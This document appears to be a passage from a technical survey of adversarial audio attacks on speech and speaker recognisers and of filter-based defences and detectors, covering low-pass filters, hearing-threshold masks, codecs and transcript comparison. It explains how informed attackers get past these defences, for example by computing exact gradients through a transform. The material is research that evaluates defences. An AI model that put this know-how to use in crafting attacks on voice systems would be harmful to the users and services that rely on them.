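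The two strongest transforms rebuild the speech from a compact description instead of applying an ordinary filter. One reduces the audio to a mel spectrum of 80 bands, discards the phase and estimates a new waveform from what is left. The other, linear predictive coding, describes the vocal tract's effect on each 25-millisecond window with 20 numbers and passes random noise through that model to rebuild the speech. Both keep little except what identifies the speech sounds, so the attacker has to alter those sounds. To break either transform, the attacker had to raise the perturbation's peak more than 25-fold. With the peak limited to 500, both detectors still had an AUC of at least 0.94, even though the perturbations were about 15 dB louder than those that defeated the shelf filter.

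The success of the attack on linear predictive coding also depended heavily on the attacker's gradient. At first, Hussain and colleagues computed gradients as if the transform changed nothing, an approximation that had been good enough for the shelf filter. The detector stayed 100% accurate even when the perturbation was louder than the speech. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of failure as a warning sign, because an attack with practically no limit on its size should always succeed. When Hussain and colleagues used the transform's real gradient, the attack succeeded at −16.7 dB.

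Making attacks louder did not help them evade detection if they were computed for the undefended recogniser, without knowledge of the transform. Both of the stronger detectors still had an AUC of 0.99 when these attacks were amplified to as much as −5.4 dB.

### Why one filter cost 1 dB and another 10 dB

Averaging made Yang and colleagues' attack about 10 dB louder, while the shelf filter made the attack in *WaveGuard* only about 1 dB louder. Both groups attacked DeepSpeech and drew on the same 100 Common Voice recordings, so neither the recogniser nor the speech obviously explains the difference.

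Some of the gap in final loudness comes from differences between the attacks. With no defence, Yang and colleagues' perturbations averaged −35.7 dB on Common Voice, compared with −45.3 dB for Hussain and colleagues. The choice of target phrases cannot explain this difference, since Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character adds only about 0.1 dB. Hussain and colleagues' optimiser was probably better at shrinking the perturbation. The increase over each study's own baseline is therefore a fairer comparison than the final level, and for downsampling the two increases are close, at 14.7 and 12.6 dB.

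The attackers' tasks also differed. Hussain and colleagues' attacker had to fool the recogniser both with and without the filter. This should have made the attack louder, so it cannot explain why overcoming the shelf filter took so little extra noise. However, their attacks could fool the detector without producing the target transcription exactly, and a perturbation that gets one letter wrong can be quieter than one that gets every letter right. Yang and colleagues' attacks produced the exact target more often.

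The filters probably explain most of the remaining difference. An average over seven samples at 16 kHz halves the amplitude of a tone at 1.4 kHz, removes one at 2.3 kHz, and passes less than a quarter of the amplitude of anything higher. For a recording with a centroid of 2 kHz, the shelf filter barely changes frequencies between about 200 Hz and 3 kHz, which is close to the range of an old telephone line. An attacker can work inside that band without the filter making the attack any harder.

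Bandwidth alone does not explain the results, since downsampling to 8 kHz keeps frequencies up to 4 kHz but still hindered the attacker more than averaging did. If the software downsamples by dropping every second sample, components above 4 kHz reappear as false lower ones, and interpolation adds further errors. These errors could explain the difference, and they would also fit the damage that downsampling did to clean speech.

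Filters therefore seem harder for an attacker to get around the more they damage speech frequencies. If so, a 7 kHz low-pass filter should be among the easiest to get around, because it leaves almost all of those frequencies intact.

### Filters in front of speaker recognition

The broadest comparison of transforms, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), tested 22 of them on a system that had to recognise ten speakers. The attacker only needed the system to name the wrong speaker, which is easier than making a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence, so the results probably somewhat understate how well filters would work against targeted attacks.

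A low-pass filter lowered accuracy on clean recordings from 99.8% to 96.9%. Attackers who did not know about the filter could sometimes still defeat it by using a stronger perturbation than was needed to fool the unfiltered system. When the perturbation only just changed the unfiltered system's answer, the filtered system still named the right speaker 84.6% of the time. When the same attack continued until the unfiltered system was very confident in the wrong name, accuracy with the filter was 0%. These stronger perturbations were about 23 dB louder, but still far quieter than the speech, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB.

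Chen and colleagues tested low-pass filtering, band-pass filtering, averaging and downsampling against attackers who knew the filter. They left out the strongest attacks, which had already defeated all four transforms without that knowledge. All four protected less against the weaker attacks once the attacker knew the filter. The one exception was an attack that searches without gradients, which needed a perturbation bound ten times as large before knowing the filter helped.

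They also tried combining transforms with adversarial training, in which the developer trains a network on attacked recordings. Against a strong informed attack, adversarial training alone gave 53.8% accuracy on a task with 251 speakers. Placing averaging in front of the network lowered this to 43.1%. With a low-pass or band-pass filter, training failed, and the network recognised only about 2% of clean test recordings.

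### Informed tests on current recognisers

No published experiment appears to have put a plain low-pass filter in front of Whisper or wav2vec 2.0 and attacked the filter and model together. The low-pass test in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* used an attacker who didn't know about the filter. Sadasivan and colleagues also used an unaware attacker when they tested resampling and compression on Qwen2-Audio, and they warn that an attacker who knew about these defences could design attacks to evade them.

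The closest recent evidence is about codecs. Prescott and colleagues first attacked Whisper without accounting for the codec, then repeated the attacks with knowledge of it, using 500 recordings and larger perturbation bounds. The attacks were again untargeted, so any wrong transcript counted as a success. The figures below are word error rates (WER) against the true text, and the first column gives the largest change to any audio sample as a share of the speech's peak amplitude.

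| Largest change | Whisper, no codec | MP3, informed | Opus, informed | DAC (neural), informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (−46 dB) | 76.8% | 59.2% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% (−40 dB) | 82.1% | 104.7% | 32.6% | 8.7% |
| 2% (−34 dB) | 95.5% | 107.5% | 55.1% | 16.1% |

MP3 compression had halved Whisper's errors under a weaker attack that did not account for it, but when the attacker knew about the compression, it led to more errors than no defence at the two larger bounds. Opus did better than MP3, and the neural codec appears to stop the attack almost completely.

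That appearance is misleading, because this attack computed gradients as if every codec left its input unchanged. The approximation ignores how a neural codec chooses entries from its learned tables. Prescott and colleagues found that the attack had barely made progress on its own objective. They then built a second attack that replaced the choice of a single entry with a smooth blend of several. It made much more progress and caused considerably more errors in the settings that had looked safest. A low-pass filter presents no comparable obstacle, because the attacker can compute its exact gradient.

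Two other recent attacks give less direct evidence about filters. Protopopov's attack on wav2vec 2.0 allowed for the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone. It shows that an attacker can compute a targeted perturbation through a known filter on this recogniser, although that filter passed almost the whole frequency range and was not a defence. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters features of the speech and then rebuilds the sound. It was computed on an undefended copy of Whisper and was not designed for any particular preprocessing method, but it kept error rates high on versions of Whisper with input preprocessing.

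### What this implies for slow feature analysis

The five steps of SFA serve to choose a set of weights. Once the software has chosen them, each output value is a simple formula in two neighbouring samples:

y = a₀x₀ + a₁x₁ + b₀x₀² + b₁x₀x₁ + b₂x₁² + constant.

The derivative of the SFA formula with respect to x₀ is a₀ + 2b₀x₀ + b₁x₁, and the derivative with respect to x₁ has the same form. The formula is smooth, with no rounding, random choice or table lookup, so an attacker can include SFA directly in the attack's gradient calculation.

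In the 2021 experiment by Pizarro and colleagues, training on SFA output gave no protection by itself, so an attacker who accounts for the SFA transform should face few other obstacles.

If SFA acts as an average of two neighbouring samples, one can also estimate the price. Suppose that an existing perturbation has equal energy at all frequencies up to some limit F, and that the attacker amplifies each frequency just enough to cancel the averaging. At 16 kHz, the total energy then grows by a factor of

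tan(θ) / θ, where θ = πF / 16,000.

For F = 7 kHz the factor is 3.7, or 5.6 dB. For F = 4 kHz it is 1.3, or about 1 dB, so an attacker who favours lower frequencies needs little extra power. Adding an ideal 7 kHz low-pass filter to SFA would not change these figures, because the perturbation has no energy above the cut-off. Both estimates are below the 10 dB that Yang and colleagues measured for averaging, as expected, because their seven-sample window removes far more of the speech range than a two-sample one.

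Nobody has measured how much harder SFA makes an attack when the attacker knows the filter, and the added difficulty could be greater if the quadratic terms matter. Pizarro and colleagues later claimed that SFA is less effective against informed attackers, but they relied on Yang and colleagues' tests, which covered only downsampling, smoothing and quantisation. Their inference is plausible because averaging and downsampling closely resemble the 2021 transforms.

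The attack could be harder to compute if the quadratic terms matter and the software refits the weights for every recording, because the weights then depend on the perturbation too. Their derivative contains the term 1/(λ₂ − λ₁), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two smallest eigenvalues in the last step of the procedure. When the two slowest candidate outputs are almost equally slow, this term becomes very large, and a tiny change to the audio can switch the output from one candidate to the other. Gradient descent could easily fail there. But a failed attack would be weak evidence of security, since linear predictive coding also looked unbreakable in *WaveGuard* until the attackers used a better gradient.

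## Recognisers trained on band-limited, audible sound: accuracy, informed attacks and listening tests

Even if an attacker who knows a filter can usually get past it, a defender can still try to make successful attacks audible. Eisenhofer and colleagues took this approach, accepting that an attacker with no limit on the perturbation always succeeds. Their system, Dompteur (French for "tamer"), is a version of Kaldi that receives only sound that is within a chosen frequency band and loud enough for a person to hear.

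The recogniser was trained from scratch on band-limited, audible sound. This should keep it from relying on inaudible sound, so an attacker should gain nothing by hiding a perturbation there. The idea grew out of an earlier test, described in Ruhr University Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019). Eisenhofer put an MP3 encoder, which deletes inaudible sound, in front of the speech recogniser Kaldi. Kaldi then failed to recognise the hidden commands unless the attacker moved them into the audible range, where listeners could clearly hear the static.

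### The frequency band and the hearing-threshold mask

Both of Dompteur's filters work on the spectrogram, the table of strengths S(n, k) that Kaldi computes for every frame n and frequency k. The band-pass filter sets all entries outside the band to zero, so a component well outside the band has practically no effect on the recogniser, however loud the attacker makes it. Few waveform filters remove out-of-band sound so completely.

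The second filter needs a hearing threshold H(n, k) for every entry, which Dompteur takes from the model of hearing in MPEG-1, the standard behind MP3. Besides masking between nearby frequencies, the threshold takes account of two other effects. Very low and very high tones must be stronger than others to be heard at all, and a loud tone hides quieter sounds at its own frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards, and very briefly beforehand. The filter is a mask of zeros and ones:

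M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise.

Multiplying S by M deletes everything at or below the threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. Raising Φ, which is set in decibels, makes the mask stricter. At Φ = 0, the mask removes only sound that is inaudible according to the model. At Φ = 6, a component must have four times the threshold energy to be kept, at Φ = 12 about 16 times, and at Φ = 14 about 25 times. The stricter settings therefore also delete sound that people can hear.

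A low-pass filter treats a 3 kHz component the same way in every recording, but the mask may keep it in one frame and delete it in the next, depending on the other sounds present. An attacker can either raise a silent component above the threshold, which adds something audible, or slightly change a component that is already loud. The mask passes the second kind of change in full, and a listener may well miss it, because people rarely notice when a loud sound becomes a few per cent stronger. At Φ = 0, the mask therefore restricts where an attacker can make changes but does not guarantee that a person will hear them.

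### Accuracy on clean speech

Eisenhofer and colleagues trained their models on about 81 hours of sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 333 others, lasting 42 minutes in total. They trained three models for each frequency band and reported the best. The table gives some of their results without the mask, as WER against the true text.

| Lower limit | No upper limit | 7 kHz | 6 kHz | 5 kHz | 4 kHz | 3 kHz |
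|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.90% | 5.72% | 5.95% | 5.71% | 5.87% | 6.18% |
| 200 Hz | 5.94% | 5.55% | 5.81% | 5.76% | 5.71% | 5.92% |
| 300 Hz | 6.10% | 5.90% | 6.17% | 5.94% | 6.01% | 6.40% |
| 500 Hz | 6.52% | 6.50% | 6.36% | 6.33% | 6.49% | 7.09% |

The best band, 200 to 7,000 Hz, lowered the error rate from 5.90% to 5.55%. The paper suggests that band-pass filters might improve speech recognition in general, but says this needs more research. The evidence for an improvement is weak. The 42 minutes of read speech contain very roughly 6,000 words, so the gain is about 20 words. The band was also chosen as the best of 36 settings on the same sentences used to measure its error rate. Results vary by similar amounts between settings for no obvious reason. For example, lowering the upper limit from 6 to 5 kHz reduces the error rate from 5.95% to 5.71%.

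The table supports the weaker claim, that the filter does no harm, much better. The error was 5.72% with an upper limit of 7 kHz and no lower limit, which is close to the low-pass filter in the 2021 experiment with slow feature analysis. The test sentences also had a far larger vocabulary than that experiment's digit strings. Even a 3 kHz limit raised the error only to 6.18%. Kaldi's model of likely word sequences probably makes up for some of the consonants that the filter damages, so the error could rise more for names, codes or other unpredictable speech.

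The mask raised the error more than band-limiting did. With the 200 to 7,000 Hz band, the error rose from 5.55% without the mask to 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14.

A further test gave each recogniser the other's type of input. An ordinary Kaldi recogniser's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when it received audio masked at Φ = 0. Dompteur, trained at the same setting and with the band-pass filter, rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% when the mask was off. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Kaldi relies on sounds people cannot hear, while Dompteur has learned to ignore them. The conclusion about Dompteur is convincing, but Kaldi's higher error rate has another possible cause. The mask leaves holes in the spectrogram that an ordinary recogniser did not encounter in training, and these could cause errors even if the missing sounds carried no information about the words.

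### Informed attacks on the frequency band alone

In a separate experiment, Eisenhofer and colleagues switched the mask off and attacked six models that differed only in their frequency band. The attacker knew the band and removed frequencies outside it from the gradient. They ran 20 attacks on each model, with at most 1,000 steps per attack.

| Band | Successful attacks | SNRseg | Clean: WER against the true text |
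|---|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.82 dB | 5.90% |
| 300–5,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.55 dB | 5.94% |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 11 of 20 | 7.27 dB | 6.40% |
| 500–7,000 Hz | 20 of 20 | 8.45 dB | 6.50% |
| 500–5,000 Hz | 17 of 20 | 7.90 dB | 6.33% |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 12 of 20 | 7.39 dB | 7.09% |

This is the closest published test of a 7 kHz low-pass filter against an informed targeted attack on a speech recogniser. With an upper limit of 7 kHz, 38 of 40 attacks succeeded, so the filter gave very little protection. The recogniser in the first row also received nothing below 300 Hz, so a low-pass filter alone would leave the attacker an even wider range of frequencies to use.

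The attacks did not become much louder either. SNRseg falls by 1.18 dB from the quietest row to the loudest, or 1.3 times as much perturbation energy. The experiment had no unfiltered recogniser for comparison, but attacks on unmodified Kaldi in the main experiment averaged 5.80 dB, slightly noisier than any row here. The two experiments used different numbers of recordings and steps. Even so, nothing suggests that limiting the band forced attackers to add noise.

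Only a 3 kHz limit made a clear difference, with 23 of 40 attacks succeeding. Some of the failed attacks might have succeeded with more steps, since the main experiment allowed twice as many. These results fit those for smoothing and shelf filters, which also hinder an informed attacker only once they cut into the frequencies that carry speech.

### Informed attacks on the band and the mask together

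For the main experiment, Eisenhofer and colleagues adapted the attack of Schönherr and colleagues. The original attack never succeeded against Dompteur because the mask deletes the inaudible sounds that the attack relies on. The informed version no longer tries to hide its changes to the audio, and it computes gradients through both filters.

They chose 50 recordings of about five seconds each and gave all of them the target "send secret financial report". They deliberately made the task easy by choosing recordings and a target for which attacks on unmodified Kaldi often succeeded and added little noise. Each attack ran for up to 2,000 steps at each of four step sizes, and they kept the successful result with the least noise for each recording.

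The last column of the table converts the change in SNRseg into an energy ratio. A drop of d decibels means the perturbation has 10^(d/10) times as much energy. SNRseg averages decibels over segments, so the ratio describes a typical segment rather than the total energy.

| System | Clean: WER against the true text | Successful attacks | Mean SNRseg | Perturbation energy, plain Kaldi = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
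| Kaldi | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB | 1 |
| Kaldi, perturbation hidden below the hearing threshold | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB | 0.5 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB | 1.8 |
| Φ = 3 | 6.13% | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB | 3.1 |
| Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB | 11 |
| Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB | 20 |
| Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB | 139 |
| Φ = 13 | 7.74% | 2 of 50 | −13.71 dB | 89 |
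| Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – | – |

At Φ = 0, every attack succeeded with less than twice the energy. Removing only what people cannot hear was therefore a weak defence, as expected if the attacker can make small changes to loud components. The protection comes from stricter settings, which also delete audible speech.

Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a Φ of at least 12. They report that the perturbation at that setting is 21.42 dB stronger than in ordinary attacks on Kaldi (139 times the energy) and 24.33 dB stronger than in hidden attacks (271 times). They also describe the perturbation as having about ten times the energy of the speech, but an SNRseg of −15.62 dB corresponds to about 36 times.

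These figures for Φ = 12 are averages of only two attacks. The rows for Φ = 6 and Φ = 9 are more reliable, since they are based on 46 and 27 successful attacks, and they still show 11 and 20 times the energy. They may understate the energy needed, because they leave out the recordings on which the attack failed, which were probably the hardest to attack.

Attacks can also start from sounds other than speech. With bird song as the original sound, five of 50 attacks succeeded at Φ = 12, with 256 times the energy of attacks on plain Kaldi. With music, three succeeded, with 136 times the energy, but SNRseg was still positive at 1.94 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of loudness in music and found that the attacked music sounded about as distorted as the other attacks. At Φ = 0, attacks using music were 3 dB quieter than those on plain Kaldi, so the mild mask did not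 require louder attacks for every kind of sound.

### How far to trust the failed attacks

All 50 attempts at Φ = 14 failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, even if the attack could not be improved. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that other recordings or targets might work and that researchers should study new attack strategies. Their premise that an attacker can always replace the recording with the spoken command gives a stronger reason to doubt that these failures show robustness. If the premise holds, a successful perturbation exists for practically every recording, at every Φ that leaves the recogniser usable. The search found none, even with no limit on the perturbation's loudness, which Athalye and colleagues list among the signs of a faulty attack.

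Replacing the recording with the spoken command would not produce an especially loud perturbation by these measures. The perturbation would be the command minus the original recording. If the two are equally loud, it has about twice the energy of the recording, which gives an overall SNR of about −3 dB. SNRseg would be lower, perhaps around −10 dB, because the command would fall on some of the recording's pauses. The two attacks that succeeded at Φ = 12 averaged −15.62 dB. Their perturbations were therefore probably noisier than the one this replacement would produce, although a listener would recognise the replacement as a spoken command.

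The mask may have given the optimiser misleading gradients. Where the mask deletes a component, the informed attack sets the gradient to zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect that making the deleted component louder would eventually push it over the threshold and help the attack. The thresholds also depend on the perturbation, since a new loud tone hides neighbouring components, but in the code that Eisenhofer and colleagues published, the attack recalculates the thresholds only at intervals and treats them as fixed in between. Replacing the mask's sudden step with a smooth slope might give the attacker a more useful gradient. Hussain and colleagues needed a better gradient to break linear predictive coding.

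Part of the reported loudness comes from the step size. On plain Kaldi, the attack succeeded on all 50 recordings with both the smallest and the largest steps, producing perturbations at 5.80 dB and −13.68 dB respectively. At Φ = 12, small steps never worked, and the two successes came from the two largest step sizes, at −13.56 and −17.69 dB. The same two sizes gave −8.54 and −13.68 dB on plain Kaldi. At equal step size, the mask therefore made the perturbation only 4 to 5 dB louder, or about three times the energy, and large steps account for the rest of the 21 dB. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a final stage that makes a successful perturbation quieter, but Eisenhofer and colleagues do not describe one. With such a stage, an attacker could perhaps take large steps and then remove much of the noise.

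The factor of 139 is therefore closer to an upper estimate of what an attack on Dompteur requires than to a measured minimum, though this does not show that Dompteur is easy to attack.

### A hearing-threshold mask on a newer recogniser

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a stronger attack on Dompteur itself, although its code and trained models are public. In the closest later test, Shah and Raj (*Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, 2024) built a similar mask into a Conformer, an end-to-end recogniser, and trained it on 960 hours of audiobooks. They attacked it with Qin and colleagues' hearing-threshold method, but on only ten recordings because the attack takes so much computing. Loudness here is measured by the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), where a higher value again means less perturbation.

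| Input features | Clean: WER against the true text | Attacked: SNR | Attacked: WER against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log mel spectrum (standard) | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.6% |
| Log spectrum, no bands | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.7% |
| Masked spectrum, no bands | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.1% |
| Gammatone bands | 4.65% | 15.2 dB | 13.2% |
| Gammatone bands with mask | 5.02% | 10.1 dB | 7.4% |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 8.6 dB | 0% |

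Attacking the masked spectrum required a perturbation 10.5 dB stronger than attacking standard features, or 11 times the energy. The mask accounts for only part of this increase, because the spectrum without mel bands already required a perturbation 6.3 dB stronger than standard features did. The two gammatone rows, which use bands that imitate the ear's frequency channels, isolate the mask's effect better. Adding the mask to these bands raised the required perturbation by 5.1 dB, or about three times the energy, while the clean error rose from 4.65% to 5.02%. This comparison is still based on only ten recordings.

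The masked spectrum also left the attacker furthest from the target text, and Shah and Raj suspect that this is because the mask's abrupt jumps spoil the attacker's gradient. Dompteur's results at high Φ may have the same explanation. The features Shah and Raj prefer, in the last row, have no such jumps and subtract a wide gammatone filter from a narrow one, so that energy at neighbouring frequencies weakens the response. Every attack on these features reached the target but needed 19 times the energy required for the standard features, and the clean error hardly changed. This suggests that a defender can make attacks require more energy without using a hard threshold.

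### The listening test with 355 people

Eisenhofer and colleagues also ran a listening test with 355 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants had to use a computer rather than a phone, but could choose headphones or loudspeakers.

The test followed a standard design for rating audio quality called MUSHRA. Each participant heard six sets of sounds, two each of speech, music and bird song, and rated every version in a set from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). A set contained six versions:

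- the original recording
- a hidden attack on plain Kaldi
- informed attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12
- a deliberately bad version, the anchor, which combined the noise from the three Dompteur attacks at a level at least 6 dB worse than any of the attacks

The researchers excluded people who could not tell the anchor from the original. They also chose the recordings on which the Φ = 12 attacks were cleanest, which should favour the attacker. For speech they had few recordings to choose from, because only two attacks had succeeded at that setting in the main experiment.

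The version people heard explained 76.5% of the variance in the 12,780 ratings (p < 0.001). The share was 82% for speech, 76% for music and 69% for bird song. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings, but the type of equipment made almost no difference to the pattern. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Dompteur forces attacks into the audible range.

The variance figure supports that conclusion less directly than it seems to, because it covers all six versions, including the untouched original and the anchor, which was built to sound bad. Those two alone would produce a large effect even if all four attacks sounded the same. The published statistics do not test the relevant pairs, which are each attack on Dompteur against the attack on Kaldi. A regression gives some support, since its coefficient of −0.905 for speech would mean that ratings fell steadily from the original to the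 anchor if the versions were numbered in that order, which seems likely but is not stated. In any case, the perturbation in the Φ = 12 attacks was far stronger than the speech, so it would be surprising if people had not heard it.

The test also let people compare every attack with the original. Schönherr and colleagues, who had used the same design in 2018, point out that a victim normally has no original. This matters most at mild settings such as Φ = 0, where a listener might hear a difference side by side but notice nothing wrong with the attacked recording alone.

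### Hearing noise, hearing a command and becoming suspicious

Even attacks on undefended recognisers can be audible. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), listeners judged 82% of original recordings to be clean, but only 36% of those with perturbations hidden by a hearing model. Qin and colleagues found that attacks built to survive room echoes were even more noticeable. Listeners heard noise in 83% of these despite attempts to hide it, compared with 6% of clean recordings. An attacker who needs to play a command through a loudspeaker may therefore have to accept audible noise even if the recogniser has no mask.

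*On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* reports that listeners notice perturbations more easily in the quiet background than under the voice. One perturbation measured −32 dB by the standard method but −7 dB in the background parts. SNRseg partly accounts for where the noise falls, whereas dBx does not.

Listeners notice noise in attacked recordings far more often than they recognise the hidden command. In the listening test for *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, between 32% and 56% of participants heard something abnormal, depending on the attack, but nobody heard the target phrase. Even when they could choose the phrase from a list, at most 8% picked the right one. Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and attacked recordings. The error rates were almost identical, at 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody recognised the perturbation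 as speech when it was played alone.

Such tests may underestimate what people can make out. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) examines a different attack, which mangles a spoken command until it sounds like noise, and questions whether earlier listening tests were sensitive enough to show that people could not understand the command. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not ask their participants what words they heard. They say the eventual goal is an attack so heavily altered that a listener hears the command itself, and they regard Dompteur as a first step towards it.

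Until then, the defence depends on a listener treating noise as a warning. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, a study of speaker identification, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker needs only a plausible recording, such as one that could have come over a bad telephone line. Their attack used larger perturbations than earlier ones, yet listeners found the results at least as plausible. However, people with minimal training flagged a different attack, hidden in a song, as abnormal in 93.7% of cases, because a song is out of place where a customer should be speaking. Whether audible noise reveals an attack thus depends on what the listener expects to hear. A bank's fraud team would probably be suspicious of loud static over a voice command, but a family with the television on might ignore it.

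The attack's audible noise gives no protection when nobody is there to hear it, for instance when a voice assistant is in an empty house or a service transcribes uploaded recordings automatically. At Φ = 6, the informed attack still succeeded on 46 of 50 recordings.

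## Filters as attack detectors and filters with random settings

A filter that disrupts the attacker's text without recovering the speaker's words can still help detect an attack. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a 6 kHz low-pass filter, MP3 compression and three other kinds of processing weakened targeted attacks but did not fully restore the meaning of the original speech. A detector only has to compare the transcripts before and after filtering, as *WaveGuard* and the detectors of Rajaratnam and colleagues do. A defender can also vary the filter at random, so that an attacker cannot fit the perturbation to one known filter.

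### DistriBlock and the 7 kHz filter

The main detector in *DistriBlock* uses the recogniser's output probabilities and no filter. At each time step, the recogniser gives a probability to every letter, word piece or character in its vocabulary. Pizarro and colleagues expected attacks to make these probabilities more spread out and less stable from one step to the next. They measured six properties of the probabilities, including the entropy and the median, and summarised each over the recording in four ways, which gave 24 scores.

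The simplest detector fits a normal distribution to one score on clean recordings and flags any recording whose score would be very unlikely under that distribution. Other versions take a vote among several such detectors or feed all 24 scores to a small neural network. The simplest detector had a mean AUC of 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack over seven recognisers in four languages. The AUC was 0.97 when the unattacked recordings contained background noise.

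To attack the detector, they added a penalty to the usual loss ℓ:

(1 − α) · ℓ + α · |s(x + δ) − s̄|,

where s is the detector's score, s̄ is its average on clean speech, and α is 0.3. They ran 1,000 further steps on attacks that already fooled the recogniser. On equal numbers of attacked and clean recordings, detection accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%. It can fall below 50% because the penalty pulls the attacked recordings towards the clean average, while real clean recordings scatter around it.

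These attacks were much louder than the ordinary attack, with an average dBx between −4.6 and −18.4 dB depending on the recogniser, compared with −31.4 to −53.5 dB. Pizarro and colleagues therefore added a transcript comparison. They used a 7 kHz low-pass filter and spectral gating, which reduces noise by suppressing sound below an estimated threshold in each frequency band. In each pair of accuracies in the table, the first comes from comparing transcripts by word errors and the second by character errors.

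| Detector | Accuracy without filtering | Transcript comparison, clean speech | Transcript comparison, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 45.4% | 92.4% / 93.1% | 90.4% / 91.0% |
| Vote of three | 49.9% | 92.1% / 93.4% | 90.2% / 91.3% |
| Vote of seven | 50.9% | 87.9% / 90.4% | 85.9% / 88.2% |
| Vote of nine | 60.5% | 87.6% / 90.0% | 85.7% / 87.9% |
| Neural network | 54.1% | 96.6% / 97.2% | 94.6% / 95.1% |

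All six versions of the informed attack described in the appendix act on the output probabilities, and none includes the low-pass filter or spectral gating. The attacker knew about the probability detector but not the filter, so the accuracies of 88% to 97% are weak evidence of performance against an attacker who knows the whole system.

Such an attacker would also require the filtered recording to produce the target text. Against the shelf filter in *WaveGuard*, this requirement made the perturbation only about 1 dB louder, and a 7 kHz low-pass filter changes speech even less. Spectral gating could be a bigger obstacle, because suppressing components below a threshold may leave the attacker without useful gradients. It is not reliable, though, since most of the attacks that Sadasivan and colleagues tested on Qwen2-Audio survived spectral gating even at full strength, although they had not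 fitted the attacks to it. Comparing the outputs before and after filtering would miss such attacks.

Pizarro and colleagues argue that an informed attack is either quiet enough for the probability detector to catch or so noisy that filtering exposes it. But filtering probably exposes these attacks because the attacker's text is fragile and changes when almost anything happens to the audio, not because the attacks are noisy. In their own noisy test recordings, the background noise had peaks at least as loud as the attacks' on every recogniser, yet the comparison rarely flagged those recordings. The shelf filter also detected much quieter attacks perfectly, which supports this explanation.

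The dilemma is also incomplete. For five of the seven recognisers, one of the alternative attacks in the appendix reduced the AUC of a single-score detector to between 0.44 and 0.53 while the perturbation stayed between −24 and −42 dB. Pizarro and colleagues do not report how the transcript comparison performs on these attacks. It would probably detect most of them, but only because these attacks also ignore the filter.

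### How many false alarms a comparison raises

Pizarro and colleagues set the threshold to give false alarms on at most 1% of clean recordings where possible, but for the transcript comparison they report only accuracy. With equal numbers of attacked and unattacked recordings,

accuracy = (share of attacks detected + 1 − share of false alarms) / 2.

If the attacks and threshold stay the same, replacing the clean recordings with noisy ones can change only the number of false alarms. Each point of lost accuracy means two more false alarms per hundred recordings. The average loss was about two points, so background noise added roughly four false alarms per hundred. For the Italian recogniser, it added 9 with word errors and 13 with character errors, probably because a recogniser is less certain of its transcript in noise, so a small change to the audio alters more words.

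The averages also don't show the weak results on a Mandarin transformer, where accuracy on clean speech ranged from 71% to 89%. At 75% accuracy, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would miss about half of the attacks.

Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for a system that attackers rarely target. Suppose one recording in 10,000 is an attack and a detector catches 95% of attacks. Among a million recordings, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. With a 5% false alarm rate, about one alarm in 500 would be real. A voice assistant could tolerate false alarms by asking the user to repeat the command, but this many would be too many for a service that sends every flagged recording to a human reviewer.

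### FIRM's recursive filter with random weights

A recursive filter computes each output from recent inputs and from its own earlier outputs. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, used one with five weights:

y(i) = c₀x(i) + c₁x(i−1) + c₂x(i−2) + c₃y(i−1) + c₄y(i−2).

For every output sample, the software draws five new random numbers between 0 and 1 and scales them to add up to 1. The detector then calculates the word error rate between the transcripts of the filtered and unfiltered audio.

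With positive weights, this filter is a kind of moving average, and it removes far more than a 7 kHz low-pass filter does. If all five weights stayed at 0.2, the gain at a 16 kHz sampling rate would be 0.80 at 1 kHz, 0.52 at 2 kHz and 0.16 at 4 kHz. Because the weights always add up to 1, redrawing them doesn't affect a constant signal, but it acts like added noise on a changing one, and the noise is strongest where the waveform changes quickly.

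Tao and colleagues share the premise of the 2021 slow feature experiment that existing attacks rely on high frequencies, but their own spectra show Carlini and Wagner's perturbation spread almost evenly over all frequencies. They added randomness because they expected future attacks to use low frequencies, which a fixed low-pass filter lets through.

The table compares a fixed recursive filter with the random one. The last three rows give results for informed attackers, each based on 100 recordings.

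| Attack and recogniser | AUC, fixed filter | AUC, random filter | Attacks detected, random filter | False alarms, random filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | 0.99 | 0.97 | 95.3% | 5.7% |
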